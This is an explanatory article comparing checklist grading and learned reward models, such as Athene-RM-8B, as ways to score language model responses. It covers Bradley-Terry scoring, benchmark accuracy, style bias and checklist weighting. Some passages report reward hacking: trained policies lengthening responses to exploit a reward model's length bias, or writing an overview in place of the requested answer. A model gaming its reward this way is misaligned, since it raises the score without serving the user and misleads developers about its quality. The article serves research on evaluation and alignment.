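# Checklist Grading and Learned Reward Models: How Far They Agree When Judging Language Model Outputs

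## Two ways to put a number on a response

Checklist grading and learned reward modelling are two automatic methods for scoring a *response*, which is one output of a language model to a given prompt. Both take the prompt and the response and produce a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Checklist grading breaks quality into written criteria and marks them one at a time. A learned reward model is trained on many examples of which response people preferred, and it gives a single overall score. Developers use both methods, often for the same purposes, but they sometimes rank responses differently.

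Some tasks need neither method. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with a key, or run a piece of code against its tests. But for most of what people ask of a chatbot, somebody has to read the response and judge it. There is no key for a condolence note or a summary of a lease, since many different responses would do, and an accurate response can still be useless if it buries the point.

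People did all of that reading for the first models trained from human feedback, and it was expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar, rising above ten dollars for some prompts. A label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Human labels are also slow to arrive. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor that costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. Automatic grading also takes time and hardware. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports grading a pair of responses to each of 130,000 instructions, which took roughly four days on eight high-end graphics processors. At Lambert's lowest rate, human labels for the same pairs would have cost about $130,000.

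Human judgements can also be wrong. As Lambert points out, the preferred response in a comparison is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. People also disagree, even on fairly narrow questions. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites 73% agreement among the human raters of SEAHORSE, a large collection of judgements about summaries, on whether the source article supports the summary. Any automatic grader is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality one cares about, and the human labels behind it are also an imperfect measure of that quality.

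### The checklist and the reward model

A *checklist* is a list of separately graded criteria for a response, usually yes/no questions written for one prompt. Many papers call it a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently of one another. The grader is normally a *judge model*, a general language model prompted to grade responses, though a short program can handle a mechanical item such as a word count. The *checklist score* is the weighted average of the item grades. A checklist can mix hard rules with looser principles. Lambert reproduces a ten-item checklist for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Half the items are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and the other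 half are looser principles, such as engaging language and no irrelevant detail. Checklists were first used to evaluate models. Their use in training grew from late 2024, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond maths and code to prompts with no checkable answer.

A *reward model* is a network trained on preference data to map a prompt and a response to one number. The data consists of *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss to push the preferred response's score above the other's. Nobody writes down any criteria. If labellers tended to prefer accurate, friendly or long responses, the network can pick up all of those tendencies, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, describes the result as many dimensions of preference "squashed into one number".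 One example of a reward model is Athene-RM-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Developers still use reward models mainly for their original purpose, supplying the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but also use them to choose between finished responses.

Both methods are easy to confuse with a *rubric-free judge*, a model that gives an overall verdict without written criteria. Lambert notes that such judges are also called "generative reward models", which adds to the confusion. A rubric-free judge writes its verdict as text, and a general-purpose model can do this without extra training. A learned reward model instead has an output layer that produces only a score.

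Giving a judge a checklist can change its scores a great deal. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, one prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge model gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of broken fragments in several languages. With a two-item checklist, the same model's scores averaged 95.2 for the translation and 0 for the fragments. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows why we can't infer much about checklists from results on judges that don't use them.

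### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of these scores is evaluation, which compares two models by scoring their responses to the same prompts. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, since both take in generated text and output a measure of its quality, but that researchers have built a separate literature around each. By his count, citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total.

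Another use is picking the best of several samples, or best-of-N. The language model writes N responses to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of this on maths and coding problems, where the reward models that did better on the benchmark also tended to pick better answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests the same task across five benchmarks, with Athene-RM-8B among the models tested. Best-of-N is relatively undemanding for a grader because it only has to recognise a good response among a handful, and the model that wrote them doesn't change.

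Training asks more. The language model in training is called the *policy*, and the grader's score decides which of its habits grow stronger. Two training methods matter for comparing the graders:

- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, widening the gap between the probability it gives to the preferred response and the probability it gives to the rejected one. The training loop itself contains no reward model, but a reward model or a checklist can decide beforehand which response in each pair carries the "preferred" label.
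- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and a grader scores each of them. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Either grader works with either method, so the graders can be compared directly by holding the policy and the prompts fixed, swapping the grader, and comparing the resulting models. A grader that does well on a benchmark may still train a poor model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark for reward models, treats accuracy as a prerequisite for good training but finds that it is not sufficient. One reason is that the policy keeps changing in response to the score and may learn to raise it without improving, which is known as reward hacking.

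### The meeting email

A small example shows how the two graders can come apart. Suppose a user gives this prompt: "Decline a meeting in under 80 words, without apologising, and offer two other dates." One response, the plain email, reads:

> Hi Dana, I can't make Thursday's budget meeting. I could do Monday the 9th or Wednesday the 11th instead. Tell me which suits you and I'll send an invitation.

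Another response, the warm email, reads:

> Hi Dana, thank you for setting this up. I'm sorry, but I can't join the budget meeting on Thursday. I know how much work you've put into the numbers, and I want to give them my full attention. Would Monday the 9th suit you? I'm happy to fit around your morning, and I'll read the draft beforehand so we can get straight to your questions.

The table gives each email a set of scores, all invented for illustration. The checklist has four equally weighted items, each scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

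| Invented scores | Plain email | Warm email |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the meeting | 1 | 1 |
| Under 80 words | 1 (29 words) | 1 (71 words) |
| Does not apologise | 1 | 0 |
| Offers two other dates | 1 | 0 |
| **Checklist score** | **1.00** | **0.50** |
| **Reward model score** | **1.4** | **2.6** |

The checklist and the reward model use unrelated scales, so only their rankings of responses can be compared. A checklist score of 0.50 means that the response failed items carrying half of the list's total weight, whereas a reward model's score of 2.6 has meaning only relative to its score for another response to the same prompt. Here the two methods rank the responses in opposite orders.

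The plain email scores higher on the checklist because it meets all of the user's conditions, while the warm email breaks two. The warm email gets no credit for its warmth because no checklist item covers it. Some developers exclude such qualities on purpose. The grading prompt in *CARE* (2026), a method for training with checklists, tells the judge model to ignore length, attractive formatting and politeness. The judge prompt in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) allows both objective and subjective criteria but puts the objective ones first. It classes word limits and forbidden content as objective, and an instruction to use a professional tone as subjective.

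A reward model might prefer the warm email because its training pairs come from all sorts of prompts, and across that range a considerate, fuller reply probably beats a curt one more often than not. In the introduction to the RLHF Book, Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. One reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while the other sympathises and then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. Lambert credits preference training with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots. Some of the tendency is bias. Lambert lists verbosity and flattery among the habits that appear in preference data, and Gehrmann collects studies in which reward models favoured longer responses or weighed style more heavily than content. The warm email is more than twice as long as the plain one and much nicer to Dana.

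The flip isn't inevitable. A labeller who rereads the prompt will notice the missing date, and a reward model trained on enough such labels may learn to give emails with that omission a lower score. The checklist also has a weakness. An even shorter email scores 1.00 too: "Can't come. Monday the 9th or Wednesday the 11th." The checklist therefore can't distinguish it from the plain email, which most people would rather send. A fifth item about courtesy would fix this case, but only if whoever wrote the list had thought to include it.

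### What a disagreement could mean

When the two graders order responses differently, is one of them wrong, are both, or do they measure different things?

In the email example, the reward model seems wrong if quality means following the instructions, since the user asked for no apology and got one. But the user might, on seeing both drafts, happily send the warm one. In that case, the checklist has accurately measured compliance with a request that did not capture what the user wanted, and the reward model has measured something closer to general appeal. One of the two opposite verdicts must be right unless the emails are equally good, in which case both are wrong. Over a large set of responses, each grader can also make separate errors.

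Real cases are often harder to judge than the invented one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes a prompt that asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Two responses each gave a grammatical sentence about a forest. The judge model with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork-27B, a reward model that ranked near the top of a leading benchmark at the time, gave one 33.1 and the other 8.0. The paper attributes this gap to the reward model being too sensitive to wording. But one sentence may have been better written, and the checklist would have missed this because it asked only whether the word appeared and whether the sentence was coherent. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

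Agreement between graders needs the same caution. When Gehrmann asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, the models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet both did worse than an older model trained specifically for the task. Gehrmann attributes the agreement to the models relying on similar features of the text, which can make graders agree whether or not those features indicate faithfulness.

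## How a reward model such as Athene-RM-8B produces its score

Athene-RM-8B is a useful example because the code that produces its score is public and short enough to follow in full. The code is in the model card, *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, which the AI company Nexusflow published with the model in 2024.

### From text to a single number

Nexusflow started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model made by Meta. A chat model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To build Athene-RM-8B, the company kept the body of the network, swapped the part that makes predictions for a layer that outputs one number, and trained the result further. Scoring a response then takes four steps:

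1. The code joins the prompt and the response into one transcript, with labels showing which part came from the user and which from the assistant.
2. It adds a marker token at the very end.
3. The Llama body reads the transcript and computes a *hidden state* at each token, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text up to that point.
4. A linear layer multiplies each number in the marker's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products. The total is the score.

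The marker is needed because the hidden state at each token in a Llama network reflects only that token and the ones before it. The hidden state doesn't reflect the whole response until the end. The code computes a number at every token and discards all but the marker's.

The code truncates any prompt and response that together exceed 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, so Athene-RM-8B can't properly grade a summary of a long report. Its score also comes without an explanation, whereas a graded checklist shows which items a response failed.

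The card gives much less detail about training. It lists the team, licence and base model, but not the preference pairs, who or what labelled them, or the loss. The card for Nexusflow's *Athene 70B Preview*, a chat model from the same family, credits Meta AI and the open-source community for datasets without naming any. Other researchers treat Athene-RM-8B as a conventional preference-trained model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call its reward "Bradley-Terry style". This is very probably right, but the description doesn't come from the model's developers.

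We have to look to another reward model for a documented training recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a six-billion-parameter reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained on the data only once because further passes quickly overfitted the model.

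### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual loss comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry about ranking things from paired comparisons. Their model gives every competitor a hidden strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. In a reward model the competitors are two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with scores r(A) and r(B), and "winning" means that a labeller prefers one to the other:

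> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the meeting example, the warm email's invented lead of 1.2 means a predicted 77% of labellers would choose it over the plain one.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice:

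> loss = −log P(preferred beats rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, 0.69 at a tie, and 1.31 when the preferred response trails by 1. The size of the correction depends on the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 27% when the preferred response leads by 1 and 73% when it trails by 1. Training therefore changes the network a lot on badly ordered pairs and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

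However, the loss never reaches zero, so training pushes the two scores in a pair slightly further apart even when they are already in the correct order. The spread of a model's scores therefore depends partly on how long its developers trained it and how consistent their labels were.

### What the score means

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a positive score doesn't mean that a response is good. Athene-RM-8B's final layer has no constant term, but this does no harm because any constant would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

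The offset can also vary from prompt to prompt. Training never compares a poem with an answer about tax, so the loss is the same whether typical poems score around −2 and typical tax answers around 5, or the other way round. Because one network scores every prompt, scores may well end up roughly consistent across prompts, but the training objective doesn't require this.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this consistency in *WildReward*, using 948 responses from real conversations. They labelled each response as accepted or rejected based on the user's next message, then measured how reliably accepted responses outscored rejected ones across the whole collection. Several Bradley-Terry models did clearly worse than WildReward, their own reward model, trained to predict user satisfaction on a four-level scale. The comparison favours WildReward because its training labels came from the same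 source as the test labels, through much the same process. Still, the Bradley-Terry models' weakness is what we would expect from the mathematics.

Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare because the models have different zero points and spreads, so a 2.6 from Athene-RM-8B can't be assumed to mean the same as a 2.6 from any other model.

The size of the gap between two scores for the same prompt is informative, but the 73% is only a prediction, so the order of the scores is safer to rely on than the exact probability. The prediction could be wrong if the model is overconfident or if the people who use the score have different tastes from the original labellers. Peng and colleagues found that the predicted confidence of ArmoRM, another reward model of the same size, differed from its actual accuracy by almost 9 percentage points on average.

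### Measured accuracy

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test how the models rank responses. They supply pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and count how often the reward model gives that one the higher score. The table shows Athene-RM-8B's results, as Peng and colleagues report them, next to those of a newer model with the same number of parameters from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The two papers give identical figures for several older models, so the columns seem comparable. Guessing would score about 50% on every row.

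| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Athene-RM-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed labels for chat, safety and reasoning | 84.8% | 96.4% |
| RM-Bench Easy | Correctness, with style favouring the correct response | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | Correctness, with matched styles | 76.6% | 95.0% |
| RM-Bench Hard | Correctness, with style favouring the wrong response | 51.4% | 86.5% |
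| PPE human preference | Votes by chatbot users | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| PPE correctness | Programs that check the answer | 62.0% | 83.4% |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult problems | 70.1% | 80.0% |

Of the eight conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested, Athene-RM-8B has the lowest score on RewardBench and the highest on PPE human preference.

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is the benchmark that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced. Its human preference part consists of 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Athene-RM-8B scored 64.6% on these pairs. People's votes are hard to predict, and GPT-4o, judging without a rubric, scored 67.7%, while the best group of judges scored 68.6%. Disagreement between users probably explains some of Athene-RM-8B's errors, but not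 all of them, since Skywork-Reward-V2 later reached 77.3%.

Many of these errors cancel out when comparing whole models. The pairs came from 20 chat models, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also used each reward model's preferences to rank them. Athene-RM-8B's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the users' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. A reward model can therefore be quite reliable about which chat model people like better even if it gets more than a third of the single comparisons wrong.

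Four of Athene-RM-8B's developers co-wrote the PPE paper, which is one reason for caution. The paper acknowledges that benchmark data may have leaked into the training of the models it tests. Athene-RM-8B's training data is undisclosed, so outsiders can't rule out a leak in its case.

The correctness part uses a program instead of human preferences to judge answers. Four chat models answered each prompt 32 times, and correct answers were paired with incorrect ones from the same model. Athene-RM-8B picked the correct answer 71% of the time on competition maths and 68% on general knowledge, but only 55% on graduate-level science. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as word limits, it did so 57% of the time.

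The IFEval result matters most for a comparison with checklists, because IFEval tests the kind of requirements that a checklist turns into yes/no items. No reward model in that comparison scored above 64% on IFEval, and Claude 3.5, judging without a rubric, scored no more than 58%. So we shouldn't assume that a 2024 reward model would have noticed that the warm email offered one date instead of two.

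### Style and the near-chance score

Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, however small the gap. *RM-Bench* gives an example from another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A sentence that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

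The benchmark tests this pattern with pairs of responses, one correct and the other containing an error, often a subtle one. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses and produced three versions of each: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Matching each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons. Easy covers the three in which the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, Normal the three in which the styles match, and Hard the three in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. In the chat part of the benchmark, the short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the long, formatted wrong ones average 489.

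A reward model that judged only content would be about equally accurate on Easy, Normal and Hard. One that judged only style would get everything right on Easy and everything wrong on Hard, and would have to guess on Normal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, likewise associates high Easy scores and low Hard scores with a reliance on length or formatting. Athene-RM-8B falls between these extremes. Its accuracy is 76.6% on Normal, where the styles match. It is 13 points higher on Easy, where style favors the correct response, and 25 points lower on Hard, where style works against it.

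Athene-RM-8B detects many of the errors when both responses have the same style. When the wrong response is longer or better formatted, the extra credit for style is large enough, on average, to cancel out that ability, which is why the model scored near chance on Hard, at 51.4%. Its accuracy could also differ greatly between subjects. An earlier Skywork model scored 46.6% on Hard overall but only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred the wrong answer in those subjects.

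Some of this preference may be defensible. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the long ones, and a summarised maths solution may leave out working that a reader would want to see. *RM-Bench* gives no credit for that working if the answer is wrong, which seems reasonable for maths. But the Hard score therefore measures resistance to style only if one agrees that correctness should always come first.

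### Newer reward models

Athene-RM-8B was a strong model for its size in 2024 but is now far from the best. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than it in every row of the table, including by 35 points on RM-Bench Hard. The newer model has almost the same design. It uses the body of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the next release in the same family, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better data. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking them with human labellers, language models and earlier reward models. In one experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, however, was enough to outperform the best open reward model of the time, which had 70 billion parameters.

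Part of the checking resembled checklist grading. A language model wrote notes for each pair on what a good response should do and how to judge it, and human annotators worked from these notes. In a small trial, annotation improved the resulting reward model by an average of 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. Skywork-Reward-V2 receives no written criteria when it scores a response, but written criteria helped to produce some of the labels it was trained on, so the two methods are not entirely separate. Its lowest score across the six categories of RewardBench 2 was 66.2%, for following precise instructions.

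Skywork-Reward-V2 dates from 2025, so it may not be the current best either. Results from Athene-RM-8B, especially those involving long or heavily formatted responses, may not hold for newer reward models.

### Athene-RM-8B as a training reward

Researchers have nevertheless kept using Athene-RM-8B to train language models, partly because it did well in PPE's training experiment. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users. For GRPO, they used the raw scores as rewards. For DPO, they had the policy write several responses to each prompt, then labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

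Both methods suit a Bradley-Terry score. GRPO compares each response's score with the group average, which removes the arbitrary offset for that prompt, and building DPO pairs this way uses only the order of the scores.

The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 32.0% to 62.8% after training with a form of DPO that generates new responses throughout. The judge was GPT-4o without a checklist, so one proxy was used to evaluate a model trained on another. On MATH500, a set of maths problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

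The responses also grew longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the reward model's bias towards length. They left the reward unchanged and adjusted for length afterwards, when choosing among checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training). They selected the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised Athene-RM-8B score on about 470 held-out prompts.

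Normalising scores for length is a sensible precaution, but the result depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Suppose that normalising means dividing the score by the number of tokens, and that one checkpoint averages a score of 2 with 200 tokens and another a score of 3 with 400. The first ranks higher, with 0.010 per token against 0.0075. Subtracting 5 from every score makes no difference to Bradley-Terry training, but the averages become −3 and −2, the scores per token become −0.015 and −0.005, and the second checkpoint ranks higher. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their selection method generalised well, so the problem may not have arisen for them. Anyone who uses the method with another reward model should check where its scores lie relative to zero.

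DARLING, a method by Li and colleagues, rewards a policy for responses that are both good and different from one another. It multiplies Athene-RM-8B's score by a measure of how distinct each response is from the rest of its group. Li and colleagues chose to multiply rather than add because the two quantities have different scales. But the product also depends on where the score's zero point is, so if two responses both score −2, the more distinct one gets the lower reward.

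DARLING still did better than ordinary GRPO on both win rate and variety. Ordinary GRPO with Athene-RM-8B raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the average number of distinct answers the model gave to the same prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. This fall isn't surprising, because a reward model scores each response separately, so its score doesn't reflect variety across responses. DARLING reached a win rate of 55.2% and averaged 5.49 distinct answers.

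Li and colleagues also found that small gaps in the reward can harm training. Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In a group of two, the policy would then learn as much from scores of 4.48 and 4.47 as from a decisive gap of 4, even though a difference of 0.01 may be noise. When they left out the division, the win rate for ordinary GRPO rose from 48.7% to 52.6%.

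## How a checklist is written, graded and added up

Producing a checklist score involves writing the items, grading them and combining the grades. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* documents all three steps and includes its grading prompts, so its pipeline is a good one to follow. The method is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF).

### Writing the items

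RLCF defines a response as acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every item. A checklist can only fit that definition if it covers most of what matters and asks for nothing the instruction doesn't imply. RLCF also aims for items that are objective and *atomic*, meaning each one tests a single thing. "Does the email decline the meeting and offer two other dates?" isn't atomic because it tests two things, and a judge would struggle to give the warm email a yes or a no.

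The simplest way to get a checklist is direct extraction, in which a language model reads the instruction and writes the list. The list may only restate the instruction item by item. For the meeting email, direct extraction would probably produce the four items in the earlier table and nothing about courtesy.

In the candidate-based method, four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each respond to the instruction, so the responses vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family then reads the responses and writes a checklist of the ways they could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. If one of the small models made up an illness to excuse the user, the checklist might include an item about invented details, which direct extraction would probably miss.

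The RLCF team compared the two methods on InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500.

| Quality of the checklist | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by GPT-4o | Direct, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 56.0% | 38.0% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Atomic | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
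| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Natural | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based method overall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The biggest gain, in atomicity, almost disappears in GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o also favours direct extraction on comprehensiveness, even though poor coverage was one of the main worries about that method. Human raters preferred the candidate-based checklist overall for 28 instructions and the directly extracted one for 19, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's overall preference is harder to attribute to chance because it comes from a larger sample. Training with candidate-based checklists also produced a somewhat better model, which is probably more useful evidence than the ratings.

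In early training runs, policies sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of the response the user wanted instead of the response itself. To close this gap in the checklists, the team added one "universal requirement" to each of them, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. This item breaks the team's rule about atomic questions. It also brings back a broad judgement of tone and relevance, the kind a reward model learns from preference data.

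The team used the candidate-based method to build WildChecklists, which has checklists for 130,000 instructions that real users gave to chatbots. In a copy on the Hugging Face platform, *wildchecklists en shuffled*, one item for a requested 2,500-word article on spiderweb tattoos is whether the text is a 2,500-word article. An item for a question about the 3D program Blender is whether the response "accurately state[s]" whether a tool called shrinkwrapping can turn one model into another. The two Blender responses scored 0.638 and 0.002, but the item wasn't easy to grade, because it doesn't contain the answer and the judge had to know it.

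Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tackled this problem in medicine and science by showing the checklist writer a reference answer. The items can then specify the facts a correct response should contain, and a weaker judge only has to look for them. The drawback is that each prompt needs a good reference answer.

### Grading the items

In RLCF, the model that wrote the checklist also grades the responses. It gives each item a number from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or a no, so a response can earn partial credit. The grading prompt describes what scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 mean and instructs the judge to ignore anything the item doesn't cover. But it opens with general questions about whether the response follows the instruction, stays on topic and has a suitable tone, so an overall impression of the response may affect every item's grade.

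The judge's grade varies between attempts, so RLCF samples 25 grades per item and averages them. If the samples are independent, this cuts the random error to a fifth of that of a single grade. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Sampling the grades also takes most of the computing time. Grading took 92 hours with 25 samples and 40 hours with five.

Language models are poor at counting letters or words, so RLCF also grades some items with a short program. A model writes the program only if it is certain that simple code can check the item exactly. For example, it will write code to test whether a text contains Arabic characters, but not whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams, because that can be worded in many ways. The model is prompted to leave doubtful cases to a "reliable and cheap" human expert, but the pipeline has no such expert, and the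 judge model grades those items instead.

A program returns 0 or 100, and RLCF averages this with the judge's grade. If the judge misjudged the length of an 85-word email and gave it 90, the word-limit item would score 45, even though the program had correctly given it 0. Letting the program overrule the judge would fix this case, but the programs aren't always as exact as intended. In the Spanish translation example from the first section, the programs gave full marks to both the correct translation and the string of broken fragments, and only the judge told them apart.

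### The weighted average

With g for an item's grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w for its weight, the checklist score is:

> S = sum(w_i g_i) / sum(w_i)

The next table applies the formula to the two emails, using invented weights and grades and adding the universal requirement. The word-limit grade of 0.95 is the average of 1.00 from a program and 0.90 from the judge.

| Item | Weight | Plain email | Warm email |
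|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the meeting | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Under 80 words | 60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Does not apologise | 60 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Offers two other dates | 80 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **Sum of weight × grade** | **400** | **382** | **278** |
| **Checklist score** | | **0.96** | **0.70** |

The warm email scored 0.50 with equally weighted pass/fail items. The new weights alone would raise its score to 0.53. Partial credit for the single date and the other small adjustments bring it to 0.63, and the universal requirement brings it to 0.70. The same email still wins after these changes. The universal requirement also helps separate the curt "Can't come" email from the plain one, with which it previously tied. The curt email would score 0.87 if the judge gave it 0.50 for tone.

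Dividing by the total weight does not change the ranking of responses to one prompt, since the total is the same for all of them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) leaves the division out of its general formula. The division keeps scores between 0 and 1 however many items a list has, and Gunjal and colleagues argue that this makes rewards comparable across prompts. The ranges are comparable, but a 0.7 on a demanding list may be a better result than a 0.9 on an easy one. Reward model scores have the same problem, but a reader can inspect a checklist to see how demanding it is.

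RLCF scores two responses to each prompt and keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on any single item. In each pair, the response with the higher checklist score is the preferred one for DPO training.

### Other ways to combine the grades

A weighted average can give a response credit for meeting criteria that don't matter on their own. A blank email is under 80 words and doesn't apologise, so it scores 0.50 on the original four-item checklist, the same as the warm email.

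All-or-nothing grouping deals with this by giving credit only when a response passes every item in a group. If "declines the meeting" and "offers two other dates" form a group, neither the blank email nor the warm one gets credit for either item. RLCF also defines an acceptable response as one that passes every item, although its score allows partial credit. All-or-nothing grading can lower scores considerably. On the hardest level of FollowBench, where each prompt has five constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 79.0% of the constraints but satisfied all five on only 54.4% of prompts.

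Grouping also compounds grading errors. If a judge grades each of ten items correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

A developer can reword a checklist item to give it a negative weight without changing how responses rank. For example, replacing "does not apologise", worth +60, with "apologises", worth −60, lowers every response's total by exactly 60 points, provided that the judge answers both wordings consistently. The developer should divide the total by the sum of the positive weights only, because including negative weights would shrink the divisor, possibly to zero. If the formula raises negative scores to zero, it creates ties among the worst responses. Gunjal and colleagues avoided both problems by wording their "pitfall" items positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

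Gunjal and colleagues mainly compared two ways of using the same checklist. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each item as passed or failed and a formula adds up the results. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. They chose these weights by hand, and three optional items almost make up for a missing essential one. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist, with its importance labels, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

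A judge that gives one overall rating can rate a blank email as useless whatever items it passes, and can let one dangerous error in medical advice outweigh everything else. Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results overall this way and describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. But it's impossible to tell from a single rating which items drove it, or whether the judge made much use of the list at all. In that respect it is closer to a rating given without a checklist than to a sum of item scores.

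Weights can also come from data. If we have preference pairs and item grades for both responses in each pair, we can use the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section to find the weights that best predict the labels. The result is a very small reward model whose only inputs are the item grades. This works best when many prompts share the same items, since a question about offering two dates may never come up again. In *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements published checklist methods, Zhou and Tan (2026) separate methods that write a list for each prompt from those that write one list for a whole dataset. Fitted weights suit the shared lists. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from 2024, LLM-Rubric, which trains a network to calibrate a judge's rubric answers to human ratings instead of preferences.

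Fitting can only change the weights of items already on the checklist. On the four-item checklist, the plain email passes every item the warm email passes, and two more. Even if every labeller preferred the warm email, no set of positive weights could put it ahead. A negative weight could, but only by rewarding apologies the user had ruled out. To capture what the labellers liked, the checklist needs an item about warmth.

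Weights can also depend on the responses being compared. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues give more weight to items whose grades vary more across the candidate responses. An item that gets the same verdict for every response can't help rank them. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of items, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every response in a training group.

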